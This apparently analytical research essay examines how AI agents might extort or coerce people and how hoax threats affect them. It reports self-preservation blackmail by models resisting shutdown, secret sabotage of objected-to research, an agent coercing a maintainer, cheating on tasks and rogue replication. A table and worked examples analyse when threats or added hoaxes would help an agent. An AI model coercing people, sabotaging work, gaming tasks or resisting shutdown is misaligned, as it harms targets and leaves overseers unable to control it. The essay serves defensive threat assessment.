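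*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that police could not run on a human suspect. Investigators then went back to the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code, edited its notes and let it continue in a simulation. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

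Five other models often showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, though this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. A target that asks an agent whether it will keep its side of a bargain should therefore give the answer little weight.

### Extortion outside tests

In early July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack it called JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported it as the first that an AI agent had planned and carried out without human direction. The agent broke into a server, moved through the victim's network, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note.

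A Sysdig research director soon qualified this account. Сизов (2026) explains in the Ukrainian news report *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* that a person had set up the operation, supplied the servers, chosen the victim and provided previously stolen passwords. The coercer was therefore the person, who used an agent for the technical work.

Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, notes that the ransomware agent lost the data it had encrypted. A victim who paid might have got nothing back, even if the criminal had meant to return the data. If such failures become common, AI will make extortion threats easier to carry out but give victims less reason to pay.

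The clearest case of an agent coercing someone on its own initiative is a smaller one. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software tool for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then published an article attacking him personally, to coerce him into reversing the decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions on behalf of a user.

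The maintainer knew the harm was real because the article was already public. Outsiders have a harder time judging whose idea such an article was, because an agent acting unprompted can publish exactly the same text as one following its owner's private instructions.

### What an agent outside human control would need

A company can switch off an agent that runs on the company's computers. To keep up a threat after that, the agent would need a working copy of itself on computers elsewhere and a way to pay for them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this possibility in its rogue replication threat model, in which agents outside human control multiply and acquire resources.

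According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down groups of such agents running in secret. But METR gave a specific test for this danger lower priority than tests of more basic abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances and working without supervision. An agent would need those abilities to survive on its own, so testing for them should give some warning.

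METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", agents running without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training, which rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent might therefore take extra computing power just to finish its work. This is very different from extortion, but a rogue agent that did turn to extortion would already have computers to run on.

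A concession has a different value when the coercer is an autonomous AI, because a rogue agent could use the money to run more copies of itself, whereas an ordinary thief mostly uses it for personal spending. Like any untraceable sender, such an agent also gains little cover from hoaxes.

### How an AI differs from an armed group

Unlike the IRA, an unknown agent has no record of real attacks. Knowing which model it runs on hardly helps the target, since millions of people may use the same model. Anyone can also easily claim to be an escaped AI. If one in 10,000 such claims were true, a target would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to raise its belief to 2%, the level at which it paid in the earlier example.

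For many demands, the target doesn't need to know whether the sender is an AI. A company that sees its own stolen files only has to judge whether the sender will publish them. But investigators need to know, because arresting a human sender may end the threat, while copies of an AI agent could continue it.

An agent's promise of silence is also harder to trust if copies of the agent hold the same stolen files. Suppose there are ten copies, and each has a 90% chance of keeping the promise. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is only 35%. Copies of one model probably behave more alike than ten strangers would, so the true figure should lie between 35% and 90%. One copy may also be unable to make promises for the others, so a target that pays might soon receive a demand from a second copy.

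A shared account would not show which agent sent a message. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Two messages from one account could therefore come from agents with different information and goals. Unlike the IRA, whose leaders could plausibly promise to stop the bombing, an agent's copies may have no leader who could make such a promise.

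A rogue AI also has less to lose by lying than ETA did, since it has no supporters to offend and can pick another name if people stop believing threats made under its first.

Demonstrations are riskier for an agent than for a bomber with a second bomb hidden elsewhere. An agent that proves it can get into a system also alerts defenders to look for the weakness, which they may be able to fix. In the earlier example, paying a sender whom the target fully believes is worth 5,000, and the price is 100. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping the agent before the deadline, paying is worth only 50, which is less than the price. Defenders lose this advantage once the agent has copied the data, because fixing the weakness doesn't remove the agent's copy.

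If assessors know which model is involved and have a record of its work, they can also do as AISI did and rerun the model many times to see how often it carries out the harm. With an armed group, they would have to wait for more attacks. The method fails when the model recognises the simulation, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from these experiments.

### How hoaxes affect four kinds of AI threat

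The table shows how each effect of hoaxes would change an agent's position and which assumption would cancel or reverse that effect. The entries are based on reasoning about incentives and on evidence from human coercers, because the record of AI coercion is far too short to test them.

| What the agent does | Discounting | Desensitisation | Exhaustion | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands money for stolen data that the victim can check | Little effect, unless hoaxers can show the same data | Hurts slightly, unless the agent is still inside the victim's network | Helps slightly, unless the victim won't pay until outside experts confirm the theft | Helps, unless the victim gives the proof to police |
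| Makes a mass-casualty threat that nobody can check | Hurts a lot, unless the concession is cheap enough to make at very low odds | Hurts, unless a recent attack has revived people's fear | Helps slightly, unless a longer investigation would have confirmed the threat | Helps, unless investigators can trace most of the hoaxes to one sender |
| Plans harm and makes no demand | Helps, unless assessors spend the time they save on better leads | Helps, unless the plan depends on people reacting to an alarm | Helps, unless the flood leads to more staff or faster checks | Helps slightly, unless hoaxes lead to closer monitoring |
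| Threatens a few experts to deter its own shutdown | Little effect, unless the experts can't tell which messages are the agent's | Hurts, unless tired staff also miss signs that they should shut it down | Helps, unless staff shut agents down whenever they are in doubt | Little effect, unless the agent has copies that nobody has found |

Suppose one threat involving stolen data in 1,000 is real, and only one hoaxer in 10,000 could produce the files that the sender shows. The victim should then be about 91% sure that the theft is real. The hoaxes barely reduce the agent's leverage, and they still keep police busy with other senders. If the files have already leaked and many hoaxers can show them, the victim can't use them to tell the agent from a hoaxer.

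So hoaxes should help this agent a little on balance. But like many human extortionists, it may still collect nothing, because the victim can't check that it and its copies will delete the files.

An agent that claims it can kill thousands of people but offers no evidence is in the same position as the nuclear hoaxers. Other people's hoaxes reduce its leverage far more than they help it hide. If the agent demanded something easy to grant, such as the publication of a statement, a government might agree even if it thought the threat was very unlikely to be real, but the government would then receive many more such demands.

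The danger is that everyone ignores an agent with real means and it then carries out its threat. Assessors should not count on it to hesitate. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, models that attacked wrote about possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs, depending on the model. The attacks were on software, so they are weak evidence about killing, but they show that an agent can pursue a task without considering whom it hurts.

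An AI that intends harm and makes no demand doesn't need anyone to believe it, so it gains from every way hoaxes weaken a defence. Lynch and colleagues found a mild version of this behaviour in a simulation. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a research task it had objected to, and it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the staff would just restart it. Ten of the other eleven models never secretly sabotaged the work. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce this behaviour, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

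Emailed hoax threats may give an AI coercer less cover than the human cases suggest. AISI discovered its July incident because a security system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Hoax threats would not have hidden that traffic, though they might have delayed the people investigating it. A flood of false alarms from the security system would be a bigger problem, because the real alarm would look like the others.

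An AI agent that threatens its operators to avoid being shut down has to convince perhaps five or ten people. They can inspect its records and may know more than it does about what it can access, so thousands of public messages from people pretending to be the agent should hardly affect them. But they may have read many blackmail messages from tests, and could mistake a real one for another test.

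These experts should also need a lot of convincing, because leaving a hostile agent running gives it time to become more dangerous. Suppose this risk is equivalent to a loss of 1,000, and giving in to a real threat would save 5,000. They should give in only if they are at least 20% sure the agent can carry out its threat, compared with 2% for the payment of 100. Even then, switching the agent off may remove the threat altogether.

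Exhausting the staff who check threats can still help the agent, because delay is part of its goal. If staff need two days to check a threat and leave the agent on in the meantime, it gains a two-day delay without convincing anyone. If they shut it down before investigating, the backlog of threats keeps it off for longer.

### Whether an agent would add hoaxes of its own

An agent could produce hoaxes with very little effort, and the invented accounts in AISI's test suggest that some models would do so. Whether the hoaxes would help the agent depends mostly on whether it needs anyone to believe its own threat.

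Suppose an agent makes a threat that its target can't check, and the agent is one of 20 similar senders. The target gives the threat a 5% chance of being real and would pay. If the agent adds 100 hoaxes, that chance falls to 0.8%, and the agent loses its leverage because the target would search but no longer pay. If 1,000 hoaxers are already active, another 100 make almost no difference, because the target would already refuse to pay.

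An agent that makes no demand has more to gain from sending hoaxes, for the same reason that the IRA sometimes added false warnings to a real bomb. An agent with checkable stolen data might also gain a little by keeping investigators busy. Both would take a risk, because messages from one source tend to share traces that link them, and each one gives investigators another chance to find the agent. Similar wording would be a weaker clue than it is with a human hoaxer, since it might only show that the messages came from a model that millions of people use.

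An agent trying to avoid a shutdown has the clearest reason not to send hoaxes. Its operators are already watching it, and catching it would give them another reason to switch it off.

### What assessors can change

Fast checks are most effective against an agent that makes no demand. AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer's refusal was another quick check that worked, although AISI noted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

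Checking a real threat has a drawback if the agent wants a concession, because a confirmed threat is more frightening than an unconfirmed one. But a target that knows the threat is real can choose precautions that fit it. It might change passwords, warn the people whose data is at risk or shut down the right machine, all without giving the agent what it demanded.

A policy of refusing payment reduces what an agent can expect to gain from the first two kinds of threat in the table, but only if the policy is public before the threat arrives and the agent takes it into account. Some models do seem to weigh the consequences of a threat. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model listed its options and noted that blackmail might backfire and would leave evidence, though it chose blackmail anyway. For threats meant to prevent a shutdown, the equivalent policy is to switch off any agent that makes one,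 so that making the threat causes the shutdown.

Refusing to give in to threats would not deter every agent, since Opus 4 often blackmailed the executive even when directly instructed not to. Refusal might also lead a capable agent to attack to prove its threat is real, so it is safest where defenders can also remove the agent's means of attack.

Publicising hoaxes makes people less likely to believe similar messages, as Cloudflare's article on the false Armada Collective did. This hinders hoaxers and any real coercer that can't prove its threat. Publicity about real attacks can make threats more believable. The first reports of JadePuffer described an attack with no human in charge, so anyone who read only those reports had more reason to believe the next email signed by a rogue AI. Correcting such reports promptly also helps people assessing threats.

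The wording of a public warning also affects whether people ignore real threats. A warning that "this email is a copy of one sent to 500 companies" gives recipients a reason to ignore that email, while "threats from AIs are hoaxes" might lead an employee to ignore a real threat from an agent already in the company's network.
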